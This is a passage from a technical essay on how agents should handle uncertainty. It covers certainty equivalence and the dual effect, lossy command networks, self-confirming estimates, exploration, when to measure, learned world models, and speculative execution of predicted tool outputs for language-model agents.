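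Certainty equivalence does not rule out a dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in Bar-Shalom and Tse's proof that it does. The proof splits the future cost into a part that the certainty-equivalent action minimises and a part that reflects future uncertainty. Changing the penalty on effort changes the certainty-equivalent action but not the uncertainty part. Bar-Shalom and Tse concluded that one action could not minimise both parts at every penalty, so the uncertainty part must not depend on the action. But if the estimate is zero, the certainty-equivalent action is to do nothing, whatever the penalty. Doing nothing may also be the most informative action, in which case it minimises both parts at every penalty.

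Derpich and Yüksel build a case where the best action for control is also the best for learning. The agent starts with an estimate of zero and no useful reading. At the next step, its sensor shows only whether the state is positive or negative, which is most informative when both are equally likely. If the agent leaves the state centred on zero, the reading removes 64% of the variance. If it first pushes the state one standard deviation to the side, the reading removes only 44%. The action therefore has a dual effect, but certainty equivalence still holds.

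The other half of the theorem, that certainty equivalence holds when there is no dual effect, is still true. Derpich and Yüksel also show that a weaker condition is enough. The original definition requires that no possible action affects the uncertainty, but they require this only within a set of policies that includes the best one and the certainty-equivalent one. In their example, a sensor is exact while the state stays within certain limits and noisy outside them. A huge command would push the state into the noisy region, but no sensible policy gives one, so the agent can ignore the dual effect. For a real loop, it is therefore enough to check whether the actions the agent might reasonably choose would leave it with different amounts of uncertainty. If they would, certainty equivalence may still hold by luck, as with the sign sensor, but a designer shouldn't count on it.

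### Commands that may not arrive

The cancellation above depends on the agent knowing what it did. *Foundations of Control and Estimation over Lossy Networks* (Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues, 2007) studies a controller that sends its commands over an unreliable network. Each command arrives with probability $p$, and if it is lost, the motor does nothing for that step. The paper compares networks that confirm each delivery, as the internet protocol TCP does, with networks that don't, such as those using UDP.

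With confirmation, the agent predicts the next state after learning whether its command took effect. It includes $Ba_t$ in the prediction if the command arrived and leaves it out otherwise. Either way, the action cancels out of the prediction error, which is again $Ae_t + w_t$, so separation holds. The best command is a linear function of the estimate.

Without confirmation, the agent can only include the average effect, $pBa_t$. If the command arrived, the prediction is off by $(1-p)Ba_t$, and if it didn't, by $pBa_t$ in the other direction. For a state with one variable, an error variance of $P_t$ and a disturbance variance of $W$, the variance of the prediction becomes

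$$A^2P_t + p(1-p)B^2a_t^2 + W$$

The size of the action now affects the agent's uncertainty. If 90% of commands arrive and $B$ is 1, a command of size 1 adds 0.09 to the variance, and a command of size 10 adds 9. The designer can no longer choose the estimator and the control rule separately, because the control rule affects how good the estimates will be.

The best command is also nonlinear in general, because the next measurement limits how much uncertainty a large command can leave behind. A sensor with a noise variance of 1 reduces a variance of $P$ to $P/(P+1)$, which is always below 1, while the penalty for an uncorrected deviation keeps growing with its square. Schenato and colleagues use an example with no disturbances and no penalty for commands. If half the commands and all the measurements arrive, their formulas imply that an agent that knows its position exactly and has two commands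 left should correct about 86% of a very small deviation but nearly all of a large one, which no fixed gain can do. If the sensor measures the whole state without noise, the best command becomes linear again, but separation still fails.

Confirmation also affects whether the agent can control the system at all. If a system's deviations grow by 10% per step when left alone, a controller with confirmation can keep them bounded as long as more than about 17% of commands and more than about 17% of measurements arrive. Without confirmation, the share of commands that must arrive depends on the share of measurements that arrive, and vice versa, and the controller can't tolerate some combinations of losses that it could with confirmation.

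A software agent whose commands can fail silently is in a similar position. The theorem doesn't cover a ledger, which doesn't have linear dynamics, but by analogy the model shows what a useful confirmation has to contain. In the model, the confirmation arrives within the same step and shows whether the command took effect on the motor. The invoice agent's "accepted" meant only that the command had reached a queue. A receipt with the number of the posted entry, or reading the entry back, would be closer to the confirmation in the theorem.

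When no such receipt is available, the variance formula suggests limiting how much the agent does before its next check. If one command posts 100 invoices and succeeds 99% of the time, the number of posted entries has a standard deviation of about 10. If 100 separate commands each post one invoice with the same success rate and fail independently, the standard deviation is about 1. Splitting the work doesn't help when the failures share a cause. The locked accounting period would have stopped all 289 entries either way. The analogy also doesn't hold for repeated commands. In the model, a lost command has no effect, so the controller can safely send another, but an agent that resends a payment after a missing receipt may pay twice.

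An action can also change what a second agent will know. In a problem that Hans Witsenhausen published in 1968, one controller sees the state exactly but incurs a cost for each adjustment, and another adjusts at no cost but sees only a noisy reading of the result. The dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian, yet the best rules need not be linear, because the first controller can use its adjustment as a signal. In the classic case, the state has a standard deviation of 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and an adjustment costs 0.04 times its square. The best pair of linear rules has a total cost of about 0.96. If the first controller instead moves every positive state to 5 and every negative one to −5, the second can identify the result almost without error, and the total cost falls to about 0.40. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's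 Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) proves exactly where linear rules stop being optimal. When the state's standard deviation is 5, linear rules are best only if an adjustment costs at least 3.9 times its square, about a hundred times as much as in the classic case. Below that threshold, the first controller's best rule cannot be made of finitely many polynomial pieces.

### Estimates that confirm themselves

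An agent that ignores information can also get stuck. Suppose a seller believes that a price of $p$ dollars will sell $80 - 5p$ units a week. It charges $8, the best price under this belief, and predicts 40 sales. True demand is $120 - 10p$, which is also 40 at $8, so the prediction is correct every week, apart from noise. At $6 the seller would sell 60 units and earn $360 instead of $320, but it has no data showing this.

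The usual check of the innovation won't reveal the error here, because the innovation averages zero at $8, just as it would if the model were right. More weeks at that price only make the seller more confident. Trying $7 would expose the error, because the seller would predict 45 sales when the true figure is 50.

An agent can also fall into such a trap when it starts with no belief and estimates everything from its own data. In 1976, Anderson and Taylor simulated an agent that repeatedly fits a line by least squares and then acts on the fit. The estimates appeared to converge to the true values, and Anderson and Taylor conjectured that this always happens. Lai and Robbins disproved the conjecture in 1982 with a case where the actions can settle at the edge of the permitted range, far from the best action. *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* (den Boer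 and Zwart, 2014) shows that a seller using certainty-equivalent pricing, which means always charging the price its current estimates recommend, may likewise never learn the best price.

*On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) shows how an agent's actions can keep it from correcting a wrong estimate. In its example, the response to an action $x$ is $\theta x$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. The agent always chooses $x = \hat{\theta} - 1$, where $\hat{\theta}$ is its current estimate of $\theta$. The true $\theta$ is 2.5, so the agent would choose 1.5 if it knew the truth. If the estimate falls close to 1, the agent chooses an action close to zero. The response is then almost pure noise, so the estimate hardly moves and the next action is close to zero again. In 20% of 2,000 simulated runs, the estimate settled at 1 instead of 2.5 and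 was still there after 30,000 steps.

An agent that keeps choosing small actions can't realistically learn $\theta$ by waiting for more data, because the information in each observation grows with the square of the action. To estimate $\theta$ with a standard error of 0.1, an agent that keeps choosing 1.5 needs 400 observations, while one that keeps choosing 0.01 needs 9 million. Following Brainard's advice to act cautiously when the effect of an action is uncertain therefore slows learning. An agent that makes a fifth of the full correction learns about the effect 25 times more slowly.

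An agent can keep a false estimate even when the true value changes. Keskin and Zeevi let the true $\theta$ move up and down between 2.5 and 4.5, and in 20% of runs the estimate still settled at 1. The agent abandons the false estimate only if the true value keeps moving away from it fast enough.

*Learning to bid and bundle* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates an online florist that bids for search advertisements without knowing how customers will respond. The florist still sells to organic visitors when it doesn't bid, but it can learn about paid clicks only by placing a positive bid. Mohammadi had the florist start with a 98% belief that advertising doesn't work, in a market where it works well. The certainty-equivalent planner never placed a bid in any of 200 runs of 1,000 seasons. It lost about $465 per season, more than half of what a fully informed seller would have earned. Mohammadi chose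 the starting belief to produce this result, so the simulation doesn't show how often this happens to real sellers.

Often, an agent learns enough without experimenting. In another of Mohammadi's markets, where demand was strong and the starting belief was not pessimistic, the certainty-equivalent planner gave up only $11 over 500 seasons, compared with $25 for an agent that experiments. Its bids went on and off as the stock ran down, which gave it the variation it needed to learn. The need for experiments also depends on which quantity is unknown. *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021) finds that a seller who already knows how strongly price affects demand needs no experiments, because every price is then equally informative about the rest. If the seller above had known that each extra dollar loses 10 sales, it could have worked out from selling 40 units at $8 that demand is $120 -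 10p$.

### How much variation is enough

In linear quadratic control, an agent can solve this problem by adding a little random noise to each action. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) analyses an agent that doesn't know the dynamics of the system it controls. Apart from the added noise, the agent acts as though its current model were true, and it refits the model each time its data double. Its total extra loss over $T$ steps, compared with an agent that knows the system, grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, so the average extra loss per step shrinks towards zero. No method can make the total grow more slowly.

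The square root comes from a balance that Mania and colleagues describe. If the added noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then, leaving out constants, the extra cost over the run is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} + T\sigma^2$$

The first term is the loss from acting on an imperfect model, which falls as the noise makes the data more informative. It is small because this loss grows only with the square of the model's error. The second term is the direct loss from the noise. Over 10,000 steps, a variance of 0.01 makes each term 100, for a total of 200, while a variance of 1 or 0.0001 would make the total about 10,000. The best variance shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$, so the agent experiments less as it learns.

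Other remedies suit other loops. Den Boer and Zwart let the seller charge the price that looks best, as long as it is at least a minimum distance from the average of its past prices. That distance shrinks over time. Mohammadi's experimenting agent draws one possible market at random, according to its current probabilities, and follows the best plan for that market. In the florist's case, each draw had a 2% chance of being a market where advertising works. With 20 draws per season, the florist placed its first bid after about three seasons on average. It gave up about $2,000 in total over the 1,000 seasons, compared with about $465,000 for the planner that never bid. Keskin and Zeevi prevent the trap without planned experiments by making the agent forget old data. Its estimates then rest on few observations, so they jump around, and its actions vary with them.

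These remedies only work under certain conditions. Simchowitz and Foster's guarantee assumes that the agent starts with a controller that already keeps the system stable, so it doesn't apply to an agent that might crash while it is learning. Small variations also require an action that can be adjusted by small amounts, as a price can be raised by 10 cents. Opening the tiger's door is all or nothing, so that agent needs to measure separately. The invoice agent does too, because it wouldn't learn whether the ledger had recorded its invoices by varying the amounts on them.

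An agent should sometimes stop experimenting before it knows the truth. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that an agent that values information correctly but discounts future rewards will sometimes settle for an inferior option, because further trials cost more than it expects them to earn. But the seller charging $8 can run a trial cheaply. Its mistaken model predicts that a week at $7 would earn $315 instead of $320, so the trial would cost $5. Even with only a 1% chance of leading to a price that earns another $40 a week, the trial is worth running if the seller expects to stay in business for at least 13 more weeks.

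## Work out how long the agent can go without measuring

If an agent has to measure separately, its designer must decide how often it should measure. This depends on how fast the agent's error grows between measurements and how much a measurement would improve its next actions.

### How errors grow

Let $x$ be a number the agent has to track, such as the temperature of a tank, and let it change at each step according to

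$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + w_t$$

where $w_t$ is independent noise with mean zero and variance $q$. The agent's own actions also move $x$, but it knows them, so they cancel out of the error as before. Suppose it measures $x$ exactly and then only predicts. After one step its error has variance $q$. During the second step the process multiplies that error by $a$ and adds a new one, which makes the variance $a^2q + q$. After $k$ steps without a measurement, the variance is

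$$q\,(1 + a^2 + a^4 + \dots + a^{2(k-1)}) = q\,\frac{a^{2k}-1}{a^2-1}$$

or simply $kq$ if $a = 1$. If the last measurement itself had an error variance of $P_0$, one adds $a^{2k}P_0$. An agent that predicts a tool's output and checks it one step later never gets past the first term.

With $q = 1$, the standard deviation of the error grows as follows:

| Factor $a$ | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
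|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 5.2 | about 30,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 591 | about $7 \times 10^{29}$ |

You couldn't distinguish these four processes by testing single predictions. When $a$ is below 1, old errors shrink. A warm room loses some of its excess heat to the outside, so an error in its estimated temperature fades. When $a$ is 1, as in dead reckoning, old errors stay the same size. A car that is two metres ahead of its estimated position will still be two metres ahead a minute later. When $a$ is above 1, as with a pole balanced on end, errors grow.

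How long the agent can go without measuring depends more on whether the process corrects or amplifies errors than on how accurate each prediction is. If the agent can tolerate a standard deviation of 10, it never has to measure when $a = 0.9$. It can go 100 steps when $a = 1$, 16 steps when $a = 1.1$, and 4 steps when $a = 2$. Making each prediction ten times as accurate raises these last three limits to 10,000, 40 and 7 steps, so the agent gains only three steps when errors double each time.

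The formula assumes that each new error is independent of the last. A predictor that is off by the same amount $b$ at every step accumulates an error of $kb$ when $a = 1$, while the random part grows only with $\sqrt{k}$. If the bias is a tenth as large as the noise in each step, its accumulated error equals the random part after 100 steps and is about three times as large after 1,000. An engineer would have to compare about 400 one-step predictions with measurements to distinguish such a bias from zero at two standard errors, so it is hard to spot beforehand. The one-degree heading error in the tunnel is a bias of this kind. The locked ledger caused another, because every command after invoice 211 added one more missing entry to the error in the agent's total.

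### Learned world models

For a world model nobody knows $a$ in advance, and the relevant factor belongs to the model as well as to the world. Let the true factor be $a$ and the learned one $\hat{a}$. Leaving out the noise, the error $e_t$ between the true and the predicted value follows

$$e_{t+1} = \hat{a}\,e_t + (a-\hat{a})\,x_t$$

Each prediction step multiplies the existing error by the learned factor, so a model can amplify errors that would shrink in the real process. If the true factor is 0.95 and the learned factor is 1.05, a value that starts at 1 falls to 0.95 after one step, while the model predicts 1.05. After 50 steps, the true value is 0.08 and the prediction is 11.5.

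An engineer can find the growth rate by taking recorded runs, hiding the measurements after a certain point, and comparing them with the model's predictions at longer and longer distances. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *SmallWorlds*, did this with four types of world model. Each model saw 10 real steps of a simulated process and then predicted the next 90 from the actions alone. In the physics tasks the motion was deterministic and the models received the whole state, so all the error came from the models. The mean squared errors below are comparable within a column but not between columns:

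| Type of model | Steady rotation | Spinning top | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.084 | 342 | 1,095 |
| Transformer | 0.023 | 64 | 546 |
| Diffusion model | 0.0012 | 2.3 | 333 |
| MoSim, which learns equations of motion | 0.00000013 | 0.63 | 2,684 |

MoSim was the most accurate of the four on both of these physical tasks and the least accurate on the video game Pong. Li and colleagues suggest that its equations suit smooth motion but not the abrupt changes of a game. MoSim's error started low but grew exponentially with the number of predicted steps, which they attribute to MoSim computing each state only from the one before. The other three models deteriorated less as the number of steps increased. On the spinning top the error even fell, probably because the top comes to rest and is then easy to predict. A good result over ten steps is therefore weak evidence about a hundred,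 so an engineer has to test the model on the agent's task and over as many steps as the agent will predict.

Language models can also act as world models by predicting what a web page or program would show after a click. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024 and 2025. Given a screen and an action, the models picked the true next screen out of two candidates in 77 to 86% of 100 cases. They also wrote complete plans for 40 tasks, and a language model judged that only 50 to 65% of the plans matched a reference procedure.

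The two scores use different scales, since guessing would earn 50% on the first, so the gap between them doesn't show that errors compound. When the models received a relevant tutorial for the software, 85 to 95% of their plans matched. Much of the shortfall therefore came from not knowing the particular program, which would hurt even a short plan.

A second experiment by Mei and colleagues tested more directly how far ahead an agent should imagine, from one to four steps. The agent imagined the consequences of several candidate actions, carried out the best one, and looked at the real screen before choosing again. Success levelled off and then declined beyond two steps without tutorials, and peaked at around three with them. Simulation over these short distances did help. On a set of desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate was 28% without simulation, 31% with simulation alone, and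 39% with simulation and tutorials. The gains were smaller for the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet on another set of tasks, for which Mei and colleagues had to generate the tutorials from recorded runs. Simulation alone raised its success rate by half a percentage point, and simulation with tutorials raised it by 3.5 points.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) lists several ways to slow the growth of errors: predicting a compressed state instead of every pixel, shortening the predictions when the model is uncertain, and periodically returning to observed evidence. The last of these amounts to measuring again. The team concludes that none of them eliminates the problem.

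### Measurements that arrive at random

An agent often can't choose when its measurements arrive. A radio link drops messages, or a person answers some questions and ignores others. In 2004, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, worked out how many measurements such an agent can lose. They assumed that each one arrives with the same probability $\lambda$, independently of the others. For a single tracked number with $|a| > 1$, the expected squared error stays bounded only if

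$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}$$

If $a = 1.1$, more than 17% of measurements have to arrive, as with the controller on the lossy network. If $a = 2$, more than 75% have to arrive. If $|a| \le 1$, any positive arrival rate is enough.

The threshold is the arrival rate at which the falling probability of longer gaps exactly offsets their growing error variance. With $a = 2$ and an arrival rate of 70%, a gap one step longer is 0.3 times as likely, but the error variance at its end is about four times as large. The product is 1.2, so each longer gap contributes more to the expected squared error than the one before, and the sum has no limit. At an arrival rate of 80%, the product is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the contributions shrink and the sum is finite.

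Below the threshold, an agent can appear to work well for a long time. With exact measurements that arrive 70% of the time, the error is zero at 70% of steps and has a standard deviation of 1 at another 21%. About one step in 170,000 comes after ten or more lost measurements in a row, when the standard deviation is at least 591. A short trial would almost certainly not include such a step. The median error would not show the problem either, because it is zero.

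Sinopoli and colleagues illustrate the change with a system whose deviations grow by 25% per step and switch sign, for which the threshold is 36%. In simulation, the error grew dramatically at an arrival rate of 30% but not at 40%. In a 2003 version of the paper, they raised the arrival rate from 10% to 15% in a system with a threshold of 12.5%, and the error fell by a factor of about a thousand. Each comparison shows a single run, so that factor is only an illustration.

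When the state has several variables, let $\alpha$ be the size of the largest eigenvalue of the matrix $A$, which is the factor by which deviations grow in the worst direction. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the agent always needs an arrival rate above $1 - 1/\alpha^2$. Sinopoli and colleagues prove that such a rate is also sufficient if each measurement determines the whole state, or if only one eigenvalue is unstable. It may not be sufficient in other cases, such as their example of a system with growth factors of 1.25 and 1.1 and a sensor that reads only the sum of the two variables. For such systems they give lower and upper bounds on the threshold arrival rate, and an engineer has to compute the upper bound numerically.

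Random gaps between measurements are much worse than regular ones. With $a = 2$ and $q = 1$, an agent that takes an exact measurement at every fifth step never acts on an estimate with a standard deviation above 9.2, despite measuring only 20% of the time. An agent whose measurements arrive at random 70% of the time has no such limit. The longest possible gap therefore matters as well as the average arrival rate. Tunnels, outages and holidays also make losses cluster, which breaks the independence assumption. A designer may therefore prefer a rule that stops the agent after a fixed number of missed measurements.

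### What a measurement is worth

If the agent can measure whenever it likes but incurs a penalty each time, it needs a way to weigh the penalty against the benefit. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) sets up this problem for learning agents. At every step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to accept the penalty and observe the result or rely on its own estimate.

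Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, provide the rule for choosing. Let $b(s)$ be the probability the agent gives to state $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. Before the price, the measuring value is

$$\sum_s b(s)\,\max_a Q(s,a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

The first term is the reward the agent expects if it learns the state and then picks the best action for it. The second is the reward it expects from the single action that looks best under its current belief. The agent should measure if the difference exceeds the penalty for measuring.

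Their example has two possible states, like two warehouses that might hold a parcel. The agent gives the first an 80% chance. It earns 1 for driving to the right warehouse and nothing for driving to the wrong one. Without measuring, it drives to the first and earns 0.8 on average. If it phones ahead, it always earns 1, minus the cost of the call. The measuring value is therefore 0.2, which is the most the agent should pay for the call. If it were 99% sure, the call would be worth only 0.01. If it had to pass both warehouses anyway, the call would be worth nothing, however uncertain the agent was, because the answer wouldn't change what it does.

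The $17.55 that the agent with the bills could save by calling its suppliers was also the value of measuring. An agent that treats its estimate as exact would calculate that value as zero.

Combined with the growth formula, the rule also gives a schedule. Suppose that each unit of squared error costs $1 per step, that $q = 1$, and that an exact measurement costs either $100 or $1,000. These intervals give the lowest average cost:

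| Factor $a$ | Steps between measurements at $100 | Steps between measurements at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | never measure | never measure |
| 1 | 14 | 45 |
| 1.1 | 9 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |

With $a = 0.9$, a measurement can save at most $27.70, because the error it removes would soon have faded anyway. With $a = 2$, the schedule barely depends on the price of a measurement. At $100 per measurement, waiting five steps instead of four raises the average cost per step from $31.75 to $42.40. With $a = 1$ and the same price, waiting 15 steps instead of 14 adds only two cents per step.

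Computing the measuring value exactly is slow in large problems because the agent would have to consider every future measurement. Krale and colleagues therefore have the agent choose its action first, as if it were going to learn the state at the next step without a measurement penalty, and only then decide whether to measure. This shortcut goes wrong when one route requires measuring at every step and another earns slightly less reward before penalties but requires no measuring. The agent picks the first route and then incurs the penalty at every step. Krale and colleagues prove that the loss never exceeds the total penalty for measuring at every step.

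Krale and colleagues tested the method on a small problem in which a move succeeds 80% of the time and the agent can't see whether it did. Finishing after a successful move earns a reward of 1, and finishing after a failed one earns nothing. Each measurement subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward. An agent that measures can go back and try again after a failure, so it needs 1.25 measurements on average, and measuring raises the average reward if the penalty is below 0.16. With a penalty of 0.10, the best possible average is 0.875. The main version of their method earned 0.86, while two earlier methods, which never measured, earned 0.80 and 0.81. But every method, including theirs, stopped measuring at some penalties where measuring would still have raised the average reward. They suggest that small errors in the learned values may be responsible, since measuring and not measuring earn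 nearly the same when the penalty is close to 0.16.

Bellinger and colleagues, whose algorithm was one of the two earlier methods, had reported that their agent could switch from measuring to using its own estimates without harming its policy. Krale and colleagues show that the agent always ends up never measuring, whatever the penalty for measuring. The algorithm uses the same outcome to update the values of acting with and without a measurement, but subtracts the penalty only from the value with a measurement, so measuring always looks worse. This does no harm when moves have predictable results. On a simulated frozen lake where each move went as planned, every method reached the goal every time without measuring. When each move had a 50% chance of carrying the agent two squares instead of one, the simpler version of Krale and colleagues' method measured 2.65 times per run and earned 0.75,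 while the two methods that never measured earned about 0.4.

### When more uncertainty means less measuring

Krale, Simão and colleagues (2023) found in *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty* that an agent that plans for the worst case sometimes measures less when it knows less about the world.

Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 100 in a lucky state and -100 in an unlucky one, a safe action gives 0, and measuring reduces the reward by 1. If the agent's data suggest that the chance of the unlucky state is between 50 and 90%, it plans for the worst case, 90%. It then expects a measurement to reveal the lucky state one time in ten, which would let it take the risky action and earn 100. That adds 10 to its expected reward, more than the 1 it loses by measuring, so it measures. With less data, the range might be 50 to 100%. The agent then treats the unlucky state as certain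 and expects to learn nothing from measuring. It takes the safe action every time and never collects the data that would narrow the range.

Their remedy, measurement leniency, is to keep choosing actions for the worst case but use a less pessimistic model to decide when to measure. In the example, a lenient agent might assume a 75% chance of bad luck, which makes the measurement worth 25. The loss from extra measuring is limited, because the agent can measure at most once per step. Where a real opponent controls the outcome, as in security, the pessimistic behaviour may be right.

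### Whether language-model agents look at the right time

The rule so far assumes that measuring changes only what the agent knows. In that case a free measurement can't hurt, because the agent can ignore the result. But a laboratory test can use up the only sample, and opening a message can send a read receipt to the sender.

Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested whether language models notice such effects, using 60 short stories in which the agent may read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read stays true. In one story, a dance troupe needs a dragon head that should have gone onto a van on Saturday, and there is a 70% chance that somebody forgot it. If the agent goes back and loads the head without first looking at a photo of the hall, it succeeds every time. If it looks and sees the head still in the hall, it can no longer change that.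 Looking first therefore lowers the overall chance of success to 30%, so the measuring value is −0.7 even though the photo is free.

Half of the stories contain a trap like the photo. In these, five models did as follows, where the best possible policy would have succeeded in 91% of runs:

| Model | Runs in which it read the trap | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% |
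| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when reading had no side effects. They also understood the rule, since after reading a trap they usually gave up the blocked change or tried it while predicting that it would fail. But they didn't apply the rule before reading. A one-sentence reminder beside the rule cut their trap reads by a third to a half. The same reminder under every record cut the rates to between 1 and 6%, and the models still read the records they needed. Zhang suggests, but hasn't tested, that warnings for working agents may belong in each tool's description instead of in the general instructions. The stories are artificial, and real tools seldom come with a description of the side effects of reading, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

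An agent that can simulate an action before taking it also has to decide when to do so. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, offered nine models from 2024 and 2025 a simulator as an optional tool. The tasks were to cross a frozen lake, find a place in a building, move objects with a robot arm, and push boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. Even so, average success fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six of the nine models. It stayed the same for one and rose by 1 or 2 points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, though GPT-5 gained 12 points on the frozen lake.

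Using the tool more didn't help. Llama 4 Maverick called the simulator in over 99% of tasks and lost the most performance, while GPT-5 called it in 21%. Runs with more calls tended to end worse, although this may be partly because harder tasks prompt more calls. Better evidence comes from forcing the models to simulate before every action, which lowered average success on every task. Qian and colleagues found that the models often simulated, replanned and simulated again without making progress. As they describe the procedure, simulated actions count towards the same step limit as real ones, so each simulation left fewer steps for real actions. This may explain part of the loss.

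They recommend that an agent simulate several options and compare them, because many of the failures came from checking a single guess. The same recommendation follows from the value of measuring, since a simulation is worth a step only if some possible result would change the agent's choice of action.

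## Let predicted tool results run ahead, and commit only after the check

An agent takes much less risk in relying on a prediction when the real result is already on its way. For example, an agent can predict the answer to a slow database query, reason ahead while the query runs, and keep the work only if the real answer matches. Processors do something similar in speculative execution, running instructions that will probably be needed and discarding the results if they aren't.

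### The algorithm

Montgomery, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *OBSSPEC*, built such a system for agents that work at a computer's command line. They use it while training the agents by reinforcement learning, when hundreds or even thousands of runs have to finish before each round of learning. Each step goes as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action $a_t$. The software starts the tool and at the same moment asks a small world model to predict the output.
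2. If the tool finishes first, the software cancels the prediction and the agent continues as usual.
3. If the prediction $\hat{o}_t$ finishes first, the agent starts writing its next action, $a_{t+1}$, as though $\hat{o}_t$ were the real output. The software does not execute that action yet.
4. When the tool returns the real output $o_t$, the software enters it in the agent's history, whatever the prediction was.
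5. If $\hat{o}_t$ and $o_t$ are identical, the agent finishes writing $a_{t+1}$ and the software executes it.
6. If they differ at all, the software rolls back. It discards whatever the agent wrote from the prediction, and the agent writes $a_{t+1}$ again from the real output.

Rolling back is easy here because the discarded work is only text. No command ever runs on the strength of a prediction.

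An earlier system, described in *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025), does run commands early. While the real call is pending, a fast model guesses one or more outputs. For each guess, the software works out which call the agent would make next, launches that call at once and stores the pending result. When the real output arrives, the agent uses it to choose its next call. If that call is already in the store, the agent takes the stored result, and otherwise it makes the call as usual. In a chess test, the waiting player guessed its opponent's three most likely moves and prepared a reply to each. One of the guesses was right in 54.7% of rounds, and play took 19.5% less time. Even perfect guesses would save at most half the time, because the software doesn't look ahead again from a step whose result it took from the store.

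### How much time it saves

In Montgomery and colleagues' tasks, agents spent 47.1% of their time waiting for tools. The agents were language models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and the predictor had 0.6 billion. In 47,762 attempts with the smaller agent, 66.4% of predictions matched the real output exactly and 30.5% led to a rollback. In the other 3.1%, the tool finished before the predictor. A prediction took 0.10 seconds on average, and the tool took 1.69 seconds.

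The match rate depended heavily on the command:

| Command | Purpose | Exact matches | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| mkdir | create a folder | 96.7% | 1.6 s |
| cat | show a file | 80.0% | 1.6 s |
| python3 | run a program | 48.5% | 8.0 s |
| ls | list files | 39.4% | 1.6 s |
| date | show the date and time | 0.2% | 1.5 s |

Creating a folder normally returns nothing, and when the agent displays a file, it has often already written or read that file. The agent's history doesn't include the time of day.

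The time per run fell by 9.3% for the smaller agent, from 42.0 to 38.1 seconds, and by 14.2% for the larger one, from 42.6 to 36.5 seconds. That is modest for a predictor that is right two times in three. If the agent needs $G$ seconds to write its next action, the tool needs $T$ and the prediction needs $P$, a match saves at most

$$\min(G,\; T-P)$$

In 64.6% of attempts, the smaller agent finished writing before the tool returned and still had to wait. Each match saved it about half a second on average. Montgomery and colleagues suggest that the larger agent gained more because it writes more slowly, so it has more writing to do while the tool runs. Both agents succeeded about as often with predictions as without them.

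The method saved no time on a set of math problems, where runs took 56.4 seconds with predictions and 55.8 without. Those runs averaged 3.4 tool calls instead of 11.7, tools took only 21.2% of the time, and 55.0% of predictions matched.

### Looking further ahead

The agent could also predict the output of its provisional next action, write the action after that, and so on. When Montgomery and colleagues let it work up to eight actions ahead, the time per run stayed about the same, at 38.5 seconds compared with 38.1, and the amount of discarded text more than doubled.

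One reason is that a chain of predictions is usable only up to its first error. If each prediction has a 66.4% chance of matching, independently of the others, the chance of two matches in a row is 44%, and the chance of ten is $0.664^{10}$, or about 1.7%. On average, about two predictions match before the first miss.

Treating prediction errors as independent probably underestimates how often a long chain of predictions is correct, because some stretches of a task are easier to predict than others. In *AOSPEC*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model could predict an agent's upcoming actions exactly. It was right 20.9% of the time for one action, 2.4% for three in a row and 1.2% for five. If errors were independent, it would have been right 0.9% of the time for three and 0.04% for five.

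The other reason is that shell commands change files, so the software has to run them in order. Their total running time stays the same however far ahead the agent writes. Looking ahead can only hide the agent's writing time, and looking one step ahead already hides most of what can be hidden.

Looking further ahead does help when the tools can run at the same time. *SpecHop* (Saberi, Rezaei and Feizi, 2026) studied agents that answer questions through a series of slow web searches. A search changes nothing that the next one depends on, so the software can start the second search while the first is still running. On one set of questions, replayed runs took 26% less time with two searches at once, 34% less with three, and 40% less with no limit. On a harder set, the extra calls from allowing three searches at once raised the cost from $0.06 to $0.16 per question.

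An agent can also prepare for several possible outputs of the same command. When Montgomery and colleagues allowed up to eight predictions, the share of attempts with a match rose by only 2.6 percentage points, because many of the predictions were duplicates. The time per run rose to 47.7 seconds, longer than the 42.0 seconds without predictions. Many runs shared the same processors, so generating extra predictions for one run slowed the others.

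### When the agent changes

As an agent trains, it gives different commands, so the predictor has to predict different outputs. Montgomery and colleagues froze one copy of the predictor after 100 training steps and kept training another on the agent's latest runs. The frozen copy was 4.8 percentage points behind the other at step 200 and 9.1 points behind at step 500.

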